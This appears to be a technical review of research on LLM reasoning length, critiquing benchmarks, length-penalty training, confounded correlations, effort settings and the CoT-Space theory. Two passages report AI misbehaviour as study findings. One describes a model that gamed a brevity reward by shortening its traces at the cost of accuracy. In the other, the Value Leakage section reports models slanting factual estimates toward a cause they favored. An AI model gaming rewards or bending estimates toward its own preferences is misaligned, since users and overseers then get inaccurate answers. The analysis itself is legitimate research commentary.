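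A correct answer earns 4 points, proper formatting up to 1, and brevity up to 2. Brevity is scored relative to other traces for problems of similar difficulty, and only correct answers can earn points for it. In a variant that also rewarded short wrong answers and gave only 1 point for correctness, the model cut its traces to about 700 tokens, and its accuracy on AMC competition problems fell to 34.9%, about half its level before training.

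Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a paper from Amazon, instead penalize what comes after the first correct answer. Let $L(y)$ be the length of the whole output and $L(y_{\text{first}})$ its length up to the first appearance of the correct answer. If the final answer is correct, the reward is reduced by

$$\frac{L(y) - L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)}.$$

A 1,000-token output in which the right answer first appears at token 600 loses 0.4 in reward. If the model corrects a wrong answer at the end, it loses nothing. Checking therefore lowers the reward when the answer was already right, but not when it leads to a correction. Before this stage, the researchers fine-tune the model either on its shortest correct traces or on traces without the usual closing summary.

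The table shows each model's results before and after training, averaged over several tests. The two papers used different tests, so only the changes are comparable. The Amazon results are for the version without summaries.

| Method | Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 39.8% → 48.2% | 7,600 → 4,800 |
| Singh and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.5% → 43.8% | 6,700 → 5,800 |
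| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% → 48.3% | 7,619 → 5,918 |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 69.9% → 68.7% | 8,298 → 5,918 |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 72.2% | 7,294 → 4,372 |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.3% → 50.7% | 6,272 → 4,612 |

The Amazon method clearly reduces over-reasoning, but there is little evidence that it reduces under-reasoning. It avoids penalizing the reasoning that leads up to an answer, but its reward doesn't encourage a model to reason more when it has stopped too soon. Accuracy also fell for three of the four models.

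Singh and colleagues' training made Qwen3-4B more accurate, but most of the gain has explanations other than a reduction in under-reasoning and over-reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers already brought the model to 46.5% accuracy, using 6,100 tokens. The experiments also cut off every response at 10,000 tokens, and the untrained model averaged 9,200 on AIME, so many of its responses probably never reached an answer. With a limit of 15,000 tokens in both training and testing, the gain on AIME shrank from 17.8 points to 4.2, which means much of the training's benefit came from the model finishing within the limit.

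*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trained a model that skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems and thought more often on AIME. The model was more accurate when it skipped thinking, which the paper treats as a sign of good judgment. But a model that skips thinking on easy problems would show the same pattern even if thinking would have helped on some of them.

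### The 1,000-token limit

The limit of 1,000 tokens is a choice, and it can decide which model wins. Here are the scores of the two invented models under other limits:

| Upper limit | Model A (no thinking) | Model B (800 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.9 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 25.9 | 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 68.3 |

Papers that borrow the measure use different limits. Singh and colleagues report an AUC of 80 for the untrained Qwen3-4B, while the original benchmark reports only 20.6 for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Qwen3-8B, so they probably set the limit near 10,000. Rakotonirina and colleagues set it separately for each test, at the average length of the untrained model's outputs. They also report an AUC of 65.4 for Qwen3-1.7B with an accuracy of 50.9%, but AUC can never be higher than accuracy, because it counts only correct answers and then deducts for length. The token counts and accuracies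 in that paper are safer to use than its AUC scores.

Models also split text into tokens differently, but this is usually a small problem. *OckBench* (2025) ran the same outputs through the tokenizers of several mainstream models, and the counts differed by at most 10%. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) found differences below 9% on identical prompts, while reasoning habits led to fivefold differences in length. But close to the limit, even a 10% difference can change a ranking. If Model B's tokenizer counted 880 tokens instead of 800, its score would fall from 28.9 to 19.4, below Model A's.

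Providers usually report how many tokens a model generated even when they hide its reasoning trace, so researchers can still count them. But without the text, nobody outside the company can look for a sufficient prefix or check whether the model lost a correct answer along the way.

A more serious weakness is that the easy half counts only tokens that a model marks as thinking. A model with thinking off can write out its reasoning in the answer and still get a count of zero. On the hard half, where the benchmark counts the whole output, these models wrote between about 700 and 4,300 tokens. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by moving its reasoning from its marked thinking to the answer.

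AUC also merges verbose and harmful over-reasoning, since both lower it, but the two don't necessarily occur together. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured redundant tokens and lost accuracy for six models on four groups of tests. Across the 24 combinations of model and test group, the two measures had a weak negative correlation (−0.33).

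### Under-reasoning or inability?

More seriously, the hard half counts every wrong answer as under-reasoning, but a model may have reasoned as much as it usefully could and still lack the ability to solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B's 3.5% score, for example, might hardly improve with a longer trace.

The same confusion can affect the labels researchers give to single traces. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) studied AI agents on mathematics problems and on GAIA, a test that involves using tools. The cases it classified as under-reasoning consistently had wrong or incomplete answers. Too little reasoning may have caused these failures, or the classification may have used failure as evidence of too little reasoning.

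Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate some of the causes without needing to see the traces. They break down the number of correct answers per token as

$$\frac{\text{share of runs that finish} \times \text{accuracy of finished runs}}{\text{average tokens}}.$$

On a test of tracking people's changing circumstances, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had almost the same accuracy (75% and 76%), but Gemini used more than twice as many tokens. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens first. Many weaker models finished but answered incorrectly. This breakdown shows which models need more tokens, but not whether a finished wrong answer came from stopping too early or from inability.

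To separate those two, researchers need to test the same model on the same questions with more reasoning. For a given question, let $p_0$ be the share of correct answers at the usual setting, and $p^*$ the share at the best setting tested, including larger budgets. Then

$$1 - p_0 = (p^* - p_0) + (1 - p^*).$$

The first term on the right is the error that more reasoning removes, and the second is the error that remains. If two models both solve 30% of the hard problems, but more reasoning raises one to 60% and the other only to 32%, the benchmark gives them the same score for under-reasoning. This measure would give the first model 30 points and the second 2 points.

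*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) comes close to such a test. GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the law school admission test with thinking on and off. With thinking off, it got about 47 wrong. Turning thinking on fixed 38 of these, so most of the errors without thinking were under-reasoning, but three other questions went from right to wrong. Qwen3-4B's results on AIME also fit this pattern, since the untrained model's accuracy rose from 27.6% to 47.7% when Singh and colleagues raised the token limit from 10,000 to 15,000.

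Effort settings make it easy to compare a model's performance with less and more reasoning. Wei et al. (2026) report in *Exstill* that GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% at high effort, using about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% at maximum effort, using about 75,000, on a coding benchmark by the model's developer, Z.ai. The extra reasoning reduced the error rate by about three percentage points, to just over 65%.

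Testing at one larger budget isn't enough, though. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 41.4% on GPQA Diamond with 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. A test at only the smallest and largest budgets would have missed the model's best score. A larger budget may also be too small. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) retested 16 models that had run out of tokens, giving them four times the limit. Six then failed by giving wrong answers, eight ran out again, and two reached the end of the test.

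The model must also use the extra tokens that a higher limit allows. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three reasoning models wrote longer traces as puzzles became harder, but beyond a certain difficulty they wrote shorter ones and failed while still well below their token limits. Raising the limit would probably have changed nothing, so researchers would need a higher effort setting or some other way to make the model continue.

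Caldarella and colleagues define a question's difficulty for a model as the smallest budget at which it answers correctly, which suggests a similar test for each question. Researchers would have to repeat every run to keep lucky guesses from counting as ability. They would also need to choose the best budget from one set of runs and measure accuracy on another, because the highest of several noisy results usually overstates the model's accuracy. Some under-reasoning would still look like inability, because a model that drops promising ideas too early may do so at every budget, even if it could solve the problem by staying with one of them.

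## Whether longer reasoning causes lower accuracy

In most collections of traces, the long ones are wrong more often than the short ones. It is tempting to conclude that the models should have stopped sooner, but hard questions lead to both long traces and wrong answers. These invented results show how much that can distort a comparison:

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
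| Hard questions | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
| All questions | 76 of 100 right (76%) | 43 of 100 right (43%) |

The long traces are more accurate on both easy and hard questions, but 33 points less accurate overall because most of them answer hard questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Accuracy can therefore fall with length when all questions are plotted together, even if longer reasoning helps on every question.

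In real traces, too, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. Su and colleagues found that DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's correct answers on the MATH problems averaged 2,460 tokens and its wrong answers 6,106. But the model also wrote more on harder problems even when it solved them every time. It averaged 1,691 tokens on problems that both it and a second model solved in all ten attempts, and 2,833 on those that it solved every time but the second model did not.

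The experiment also capped responses at about 8,000 tokens. A response that reaches the cap before giving a final answer is long and presumably counted as wrong, however good its reasoning was.

### Several answers to the same question

One remedy is to sample several answers to each question and compare them only with one another. Su and colleagues sorted their ten answers per question from shortest to longest, then computed the accuracy of all the shortest answers, all the second-shortest, and so on. Every rank contains the same questions, so difficulty can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks.

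Accuracy was highest among the shorter answers. DeepScaleR was most accurate at the shortest answer on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K, while a distilled DeepSeek model of the same size was most accurate at the second-shortest on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. The exact ranks are not very reliable, because one of ten noisy averages would come out highest even if length had no effect, and the cap still lowers the measured accuracy of the longest answers.

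Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, used larger models and sampled 20 answers per question. They removed the problem with the cap by leaving out answers whose reasoning hadn't finished within the limit of 32,768 tokens. The table shows accuracy on 90 competition math problems when they took the shortest trace for each problem, a random one, or the longest.

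| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The shortest traces scored 2.2 to 15.7 points higher than random ones, and the longest scored 12.2 to 19.3 points lower. (The paper's text gives the loss as 5.4 to 18.8 points, which includes the science questions of GPQA Diamond but omits DeepSeek-R1-0528's larger loss on mathematics.) The losses are much better established than the gains. QwQ-32B's gain of 2.2 points amounts to two problems out of 90, and its shortest traces did worse than random ones on one of the three competitions.

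He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, asked which questions produce this pattern. They sampled answers from three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. Accuracy was high at almost every trace length on questions solved more than 75% of the time, and low at every length on questions solved at most 25% of the time. Length mattered mainly for the questions in between, where accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct traces and fell for shorter and longer traces.

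Some of this pattern comes from the method. Length can make little difference to accuracy on a question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time. The peak in the middle group may also come partly from the scale, because He and colleagues measured how far each trace's length was from the average length of the correct traces for the same question. Suppose a question has only two correct traces. Both must lie within one standard deviation of their own average, while the wrong traces can lie anywhere. Accuracy would then seem to peak near the average even if length had nothing to do with correctness. The distortion shrinks as the number of correct traces per question grows.

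They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for length. Its traces became shorter, and its accuracy rose on many questions it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. But they compared it with the model before this training, so the reward for correct answers alone could have produced the improvement.

### Bad starts

Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences between questions, but the attempts still differ in ways besides length. Suppose a model begins a geometry problem with a substitution that works and finishes in 2,000 tokens. In another attempt, it misreads the diagram in its second line, runs into contradictions, and gives a wrong answer after 10,000 tokens. The misreading caused both the length and the error, so stopping the second attempt at 2,000 tokens would still have produced a wrong answer.

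A case where researchers traced this effect comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for estimates that nobody can easily check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend. If the estimate landed on one side of a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. Most models landed there more often. Let $p$ be the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over prompts that put the good cause above the threshold and prompts that put it below. The slant is then

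$$2(p - 0.5),$$

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for one that always favors the good cause.

In most models, longer reasoning traces were less slanted. For one version of Claude Opus 4.7, this held for eight of the nine quantities tested, so differences in how long the quantities took to estimate don't fully explain the pattern. Longer reasoning seemed to make the models more objective.

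But Betley and colleagues also looked at the first estimate in each trace. Most models reasoned for longer and tried more estimates when it fell on the bad side, and tended to stop when it fell on the good side. The first estimate also influenced the last one. Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort ended on the good side 92% of the time after a good-side start, but only 48% of the time after a bad-side start. In the formula above, those shares give slants of 0.84 and −0.04. The long traces contained more of the bad-side starts, so they would have looked more objective even if the extra reasoning had no effect on objectivity.

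Unlike a misread diagram, the hidden cause here made length look helpful rather than harmful. Betley and colleagues also compared effort settings, which the experimenter chooses before the model makes any estimate. Higher effort reduced the slant, so longer reasoning probably does help somewhat on this task, but the correlation within each setting couldn't have shown this.

Hassid and colleagues propose running several attempts at once, stopping the rest once the first few finish, and taking a majority vote among those few. With the Nemotron model, taking the first attempt to finish reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the compute that an ordinary majority vote needed. This method works whether or not length causes errors, because shorter traces are more likely to be correct either way. Cutting long traces short would help only if the later text caused the errors.

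Experiments that train models on short traces also don't establish whether longer reasoning causes lower accuracy. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on the shortest of several traces for each problem, and the models became more accurate. Training on the longest traces brought no significant gain. However, the shorter traces also backtracked less, so the improvement may have come from the quality of the reasoning rather than its length.

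### Holding the approach fixed

Wang and Reid compared short and long traces that followed the same plan, so bad starts are less likely to distort the comparison. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 overall but about zero among traces with the same plan. Across 13 reasoning models, longer traces were 0.5 points less accurate than shorter ones with the same plan. The gap was a similar 0.7 points when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the original judge of which plans matched.

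They also had a model rewrite traces in shorter and longer forms with the same facts and calculations, and gave them to four models to complete. The longer version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark under at least one of two checks that the content matched. The typical gain was one to four points, and many of the individual gains could have been due to chance. The gain also depended on which model had written the longer version, which is hard to explain if the gain comes from the number of tokens.

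So wordiness by itself does little harm. But comparing only attempts with the same plan excludes one of the main ways longer reasoning could lower accuracy. If a model solves a problem, doubts the result and switches to a worse method, its plan no longer matches that of its shorter attempt, so the pair is left out.

*BiasTrace* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of behavior matters apart from length. It examines when Qwen3 models give biased answers, in the everyday rather than the statistical sense. Traces labeled "overthinking" had about 2.5 times the odds of a biased answer, even after adjustment for length. Length was also independently associated with biased answers, with an odds ratio of about 4 per unit on a logarithmic scale. Both are correlations, so a bad start to the trace could explain either one.

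### Forcing a model to stop or continue

An experimenter can also decide how long a model reasons. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, the software added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish before its budget, and ended the reasoning when the budget ran out. These are the results on 60 AIME problems:

| Budget in tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
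| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Every problem is run at every budget, so neither difficulty nor a bad start determines the length of the reasoning. The rise in accuracy is large and convincing, but the decline at the end is neither. One problem out of 60 equals 1.7 points, so DeepSeek's decline of 0.9 points is about half a problem. The paper describes a single deterministic answer per problem and budget, which couldn't produce a difference that small.

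The counts of answers that changed between budgets also don't match the paper's description of them. By that description, they cover all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so they should shrink as the starting budget rises. But the number of changes from right to wrong grows from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000.

Forcing a model to continue reasoning may also reduce accuracy in ways that unforced long reasoning would not. To check this, the researchers looked at 312 unforced traces from DeepSeek-R1-32B that were longer than 8,000 tokens. Accuracy was 52.1% for traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. Forced traces had almost the same accuracy, at 52.4% and 48.2%.

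The paper concludes that forcing didn't create the decline. But a model tends to write its longest natural traces on the hardest problems, so difficulty alone would lower the accuracy of those traces. Unless the forced and natural traces cover the same problems, their similar results could be a coincidence. The forced results also conflict with the main results, in which accuracy was still rising between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. The design is better than a comparison of natural traces, but these numbers can't show that a model does worse when made to think beyond 12,000 tokens.

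### Assigning the length by instruction

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Alex Bogdan's (2026) theory predicts that reasoning hurts when a model can't tell how reliable its own evidence is. He preregistered his experiment, which means he fixed the hypothesis and the test before collecting the data.

He gave seven models 45 questions under five instructions: answer directly, reason in at most three steps, reason in about seven, reason in about fifteen, or reason without a limit. Each model answered each question five times under each instruction, for 7,875 answers in total. The models ranged from Phi-3.5, with 3.8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

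According to the study, 31 of its 45 questions had no answer that anyone could determine. They included forecasts about unprecedented events and questions about invented things. For these, the only option counted as correct was "Cannot be determined". The other 14 were multiplication and probability problems with definite answers.

On the first group, the models were right 77.1% of the time when they answered directly. Their accuracy was 66.5% with up to three reasoning steps, 64.7% with up to seven, 64.4% with up to fifteen and 62.1% with no limit. On average, reasoning lowered accuracy by 12.7 percentage points on this group, but by only 1.7 points on the questions with definite answers. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimated the loss on the first group at 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. This result met the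 criteria he had set in advance.

Unlike the correlations, the experiment shows that reasoning caused the change in these answers. But most of the loss, 10.6 of the 12.7 points, had already occurred with three steps or fewer, and going from three steps to fifteen added only 2.1 points. The experiment therefore mainly shows the effect of reasoning compared with answering at once. It is weak evidence about traces of many thousands of tokens, since no answer could exceed 2,048.

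It is also debatable whether the models became less accurate. One sample question from the pool is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. A forecaster who looks at the current share and answers "no" has made a reasonable judgment, but the scoring would count it as an error. Reasoning clearly made the models commit to an answer more often, as it did with the obscure facts that Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested.

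The effect varied greatly between models. It was strong in all three Qwen2.5 models, uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 taken separately, and reversed in Phi-3.5, which did better with reasoning. When Bogdan let the effect vary by question, the probability that it was negative fell from nearly 1 to 0.935, just below his threshold of 0.95. Because there were only 31 questions of the relevant kind, this more cautious analysis is the better guide to how reasoning would affect accuracy on new questions.

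### What the model was told and what it wrote

Bogdan's data also show that measuring length after the fact can mislead. When he replaced the assigned instruction with the number of steps each model actually wrote, the result changed sign, and more reasoning seemed to help on the undeterminable questions. Using the number of steps reintroduced the bad-start problem, because that number depends partly on how an attempt is going.

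He corrected for this by using only the differences in length that the instructions had produced. In its simplest form, the method divides one effect of the instruction by another:

$$\text{effect per step} = \frac{\text{change in accuracy due to the instruction}}{\text{change in number of steps due to the instruction}}.$$

If an instruction adds five steps and lowers accuracy by 10 points, the estimated effect is a loss of two points per step. With this correction, Bogdan's result was negative again. The method assumes that the instruction affects accuracy only through the number of steps. That is doubtful here, because the instruction for fifteen steps also told the models to consider "multiple angles", which could make them less likely to settle on an answer, or more likely to question a good one, however many steps they took.

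Experiments that rely only on the assigned budget have the opposite problem, because a model may ignore that budget. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) asked four reasoning models to keep to each of three limits and recorded the average number of reasoning tokens they used.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
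| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

An eightfold increase in the reasoning limit led Claude to write 42% more and GPT-5.1 to write 2% more. The service that passed on the requests converted GPT-5.1's limit into an effort level, and all three limits produced the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its answers and still reasoned when the limit was zero. A plot of accuracy against these limits could be flat even if reasoning affects accuracy, because the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

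Kraishan tested whether more reasoning protects models from human decision biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. He found no reliable reduction in bias in any of the four models. For GPT-5.1, that conclusion rests on a range of about 0 to 225 reasoning tokens. Kraishan measured reasoning by the recorded tokens, which solves the problem of ignored limits but means that the amount of reasoning is again partly determined by the model. A sounder procedure is to compare the assigned settings, as Bogdan did, and use the recorded tokens to confirm that the settings changed the amount of reasoning.

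### Effort settings on current models

Many current models come with effort settings instead of an exact budget. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, publishes scores at several of these settings. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it covers a test in which the model has to find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives Claude Opus 4.8's results on the two earlier tests, which consist of visual puzzles. Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* lists scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

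| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, adapted software | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-1 | – | 88.0% | 91.5% | 92.0% | – | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | – | 62.2% | 71.7% | 72.1% | – | – |
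| GPT-5.6 Sol, Intelligence Index | – | 51 | 56 | 57 | 59 | 61 |

Most of these curves rise and then flatten, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* describes as the typical pattern. The only decline at the high-effort end is GPT-6 Astra's with the adapted software, from 99.9% to 98.6%. A difference of 1.3 points so close to a perfect score is weak evidence of harm. The model's score fell much more with the standard software, halving between no reasoning and low effort, but the scores alone don't explain why.

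For GPT-6 Astra, the software around the model affected the score more than the effort setting did. The standard version of the software carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the adapted version preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. The model scored higher with the adapted version at the "none" setting than with the standard version at maximum effort. The standard run cost about $48,000 at medium effort but only $26,000 at maximum, perhaps because a model that reasons longer before each move needs fewer moves. The effort setting is therefore a poor measure of how much the model reasons in total on a task with many moves.

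Some tests show a decline in accuracy. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports results on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or verifying a fact. Three of the four best models scored the same or worse at higher effort. GPT-5 and Gemini Flash 3 were among the models that scored worse at high effort than at low. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra. Higher effort may also change how a model searches, so longer reasoning isn't the only possible cause of the lower scores.

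So the newer models' accuracy on these tests mostly no longer falls within the available range of settings. But the developer decides where that range ends, and accuracy that is still rising at the "maximum" setting could fall with even longer reasoning. An average can also hide losses on single questions, such as the three on the law school admission test that thinking caused GPT-5 to miss.

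## A theory of reasoning length as an underfitting–overfitting trade-off

On many recent models, accuracy levels off with more reasoning effort and doesn't fall. A theory might still show that it has to fall eventually, and CoT-Space is the most direct attempt to derive such a fall from underfitting and overfitting. Gan, Yi and Liu (2025), in *CoT-Space*, treat a reasoning trace as a walk downhill towards a solution, and argue that its best length is a compromise between the two errors. Their June 2026 revision has the title *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*

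### From written steps to a landscape

In CoT-Space, a reasoning state is the question together with the steps written so far. Its distance to a solution is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach a correct solution. Suppose the question is how many pages someone writes in a year if they write a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. After the step "6 pages a week to each friend", two steps remain, which are to calculate the weekly total (12 pages) and then the yearly total (624 pages). After "12 pages a week in total", only one remains. The reasoning loss $C$ is any measure that falls as this distance falls and equals 0 at a correct solution.

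The theory requires a smooth surface with a slope, but reasoning steps are discrete. Gan and colleagues argue that the number of ways to phrase a step grows exponentially with the number of tokens available. As traces get longer, the possible states get closer together until the gaps between them vanish and the surface becomes continuous.

The argument is weak because it counts phrasings. There may be a million ways to write "12 pages a week", but they all mean the same thing, so they lie close together in the space of meanings and don't fill the gaps between different ideas. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the states are spread evenly throughout that space.

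Gan and colleagues describe their definitions as theoretical tools rather than computable functions. The smooth surface is therefore an idealization, and it should be judged by the predictions that follow from it.

### Why noise falls with length in the theory

Each reasoning step moves the state downhill, with some random error:

$$\text{new state} = \text{old state} - \eta \nabla C + \sigma \zeta.$$

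Here $\nabla C$ is the slope of the loss at the old state, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\zeta$ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The noise scale $\sigma$ sets the size of the random errors.

To connect $\sigma$ with the number of steps $L$, Gan and colleagues borrow from the theory of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. In that method, a program repeatedly estimates a slope from a small batch of examples and adjusts the network's weights a little. Smaller adjustments carry less noise. They assume that each step in a trace of $L$ steps has size $1/L$. If the error in the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 1, each step then adds an error of $1/L$, so

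$$\sigma \propto \frac{1}{L}.$$

The errors of separate steps partly cancel. Over the whole trace, their variances add up to $L \times 1/L^2 = 1/L$, which is 0.1 for 10 steps and 0.025 for 40.

This result depends on the assumption that a longer trace divides the same solution into smaller steps. That describes a calculation written out in more detail reasonably well, but it poorly describes a trace that is long because the model tried three methods or checked its answer four times. Much of the extra text in real traces comes from such repeated attempts and checks.

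The theory also uses the noise scale in two inconsistent ways. Gan and colleagues equate a noise scale near zero with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. But if $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/L$, noise near zero would require an extremely long trace, whereas greedy decoding can produce a short one.

### The risk bound

The central theorem gives an upper limit on the expected loss over all questions of the relevant kind:

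$$\mathbb{E}(R_{\text{pop}}) \le R^*_{\text{emp}} + \text{optimization drift} + \text{information complexity}.$$

The last two terms are

$$\text{optimization drift} = \frac{\beta L\sigma^2 d}{2},$$

$$\text{information complexity} = \Gamma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\left(1+\frac{\eta^2 V_t}{d\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R_{\text{pop}}$ | Loss over the whole population of questions |
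| $R^*_{\text{emp}}$ | Loss on the training questions if the reasoning had no noise |
| $L$ | Number of reasoning steps |
| $\sigma$, $\eta$ | Noise scale and step size |
| $d$ | Number of dimensions in the space of meanings |
| $\beta$ | Limit on how sharply the loss surface curves |
| $n$ | Number of training questions |
| $\Gamma$ | Measure of how widely the loss can vary between questions |
| $V_t$ | "Thought dispersion": how much, on average, the downhill direction at step $t$ differs from question to question |

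Optimization drift is the error added when noise pushes the trace off its noise-free path, and it is larger where the surface curves sharply. Substituting $\sigma = 1/L$ gives $\beta d/(2L)$, so drift shrinks as $1/L$.

Information complexity limits how much worse the loss can be on new questions than on the training questions. Noise blurs the details of a question, so the information complexity term grows as noise falls. With $\sigma = 1/L$ and a fixed step size, each logarithm grows roughly as $2\log L$. There are $L$ of them under the square root, so the term grows as $\sqrt{L \log L}$.

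A toy version with arbitrary constants, $100/L + \sqrt{L \ln L}$, shows how the two terms produce a best length:

| Steps | Drift | Information complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 14.6 |

The total is lowest at about 20 steps. Shorter traces have too much drift, which Gan and colleagues call underfitting, and longer ones have too much information complexity, which they call overfitting.

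However, the derivation of $\sigma \propto 1/L$ sets the step size $\eta$ to $1/L$, while the growth rate of $\sqrt{L \log L}$ requires $\eta$ to stay fixed. If $\eta$ is also $1/L$, then $\eta^2/\sigma^2$ no longer changes with length, and information complexity grows only as $\sqrt{L}$. The toy curve still has a minimum, but it moves from about 20 steps to about 34. If $\eta$ stays fixed, a longer noise-free path descends further, so $R^*_{\text{emp}}$ should also change with length, which the trade-off does not account for.

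Gan and colleagues also assume that an early deviation neither fades nor grows as the trace continues, which excludes both self-correction and the accumulation of errors.

### What the two terms measure

Gan and colleagues compare drift to bias and information complexity to variance, but noise produces the drift term. If the loss is $\beta/2$ times the squared distance from the correct solution, the expected loss splits into a bias part, due to the average endpoint of repeated traces, and a variance part, due to their scatter around that average. The scatter has variance $L\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions, so it adds $\beta L\sigma^2 d/2$ to the expected loss, which is exactly the drift term.

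So the quantity labeled as bias is the variance between repeated answers. In the theory, this variance shrinks as traces get longer, so models that write more should give more consistent answers. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports experiments in which answers became more scattered at long output lengths.

The loss that would remain without noise, $R^*_{\text{emp}}$, is the part of the formula that most resembles bias. A trace that stops before it can reach the solution would raise this loss. Ordinary underfitting therefore belongs in the one part of the formula that is held constant in the trade-off.

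Information complexity isn't variance between repeated answers either. Thought dispersion compares the downhill directions for different questions, so repeatedly sampling answers to one question gives no information about the dispersion. The term comes from *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (Wang and Mao, 2021), which bounds the gap between a trained network's training error and test error by how strongly its weights depend on the particular training examples. In that setting, strong dependence is a warning sign because the network may have memorized the examples.

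A reasoning trace, by contrast, should depend strongly on its question. If a trace contained no information about whether the question was 17 × 24 or 99² + 99 + 1, the model couldn't use it to answer either one. Yet in CoT-Space this dependence raises the bound on the loss.

The proof also averages the loss of one final reasoning state over all $n$ training questions, which in effect treats a single trace as a trained model. Averaging makes sense for weights because the same weights answer every question. But a trace that ends in 408 answers only 17 × 24, and it has no meaningful loss on a question about letters to friends.

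### A minimum in the bound

Even if both terms measured the right things, the length that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the loss. Suppose the true loss were $10/L$. At 10, 20 and 40 steps it would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, well below the toy bound of 14.8, 12.7 and 14.6. The bound is lowest at about 20 steps, but longer reasoning would always reduce the loss.

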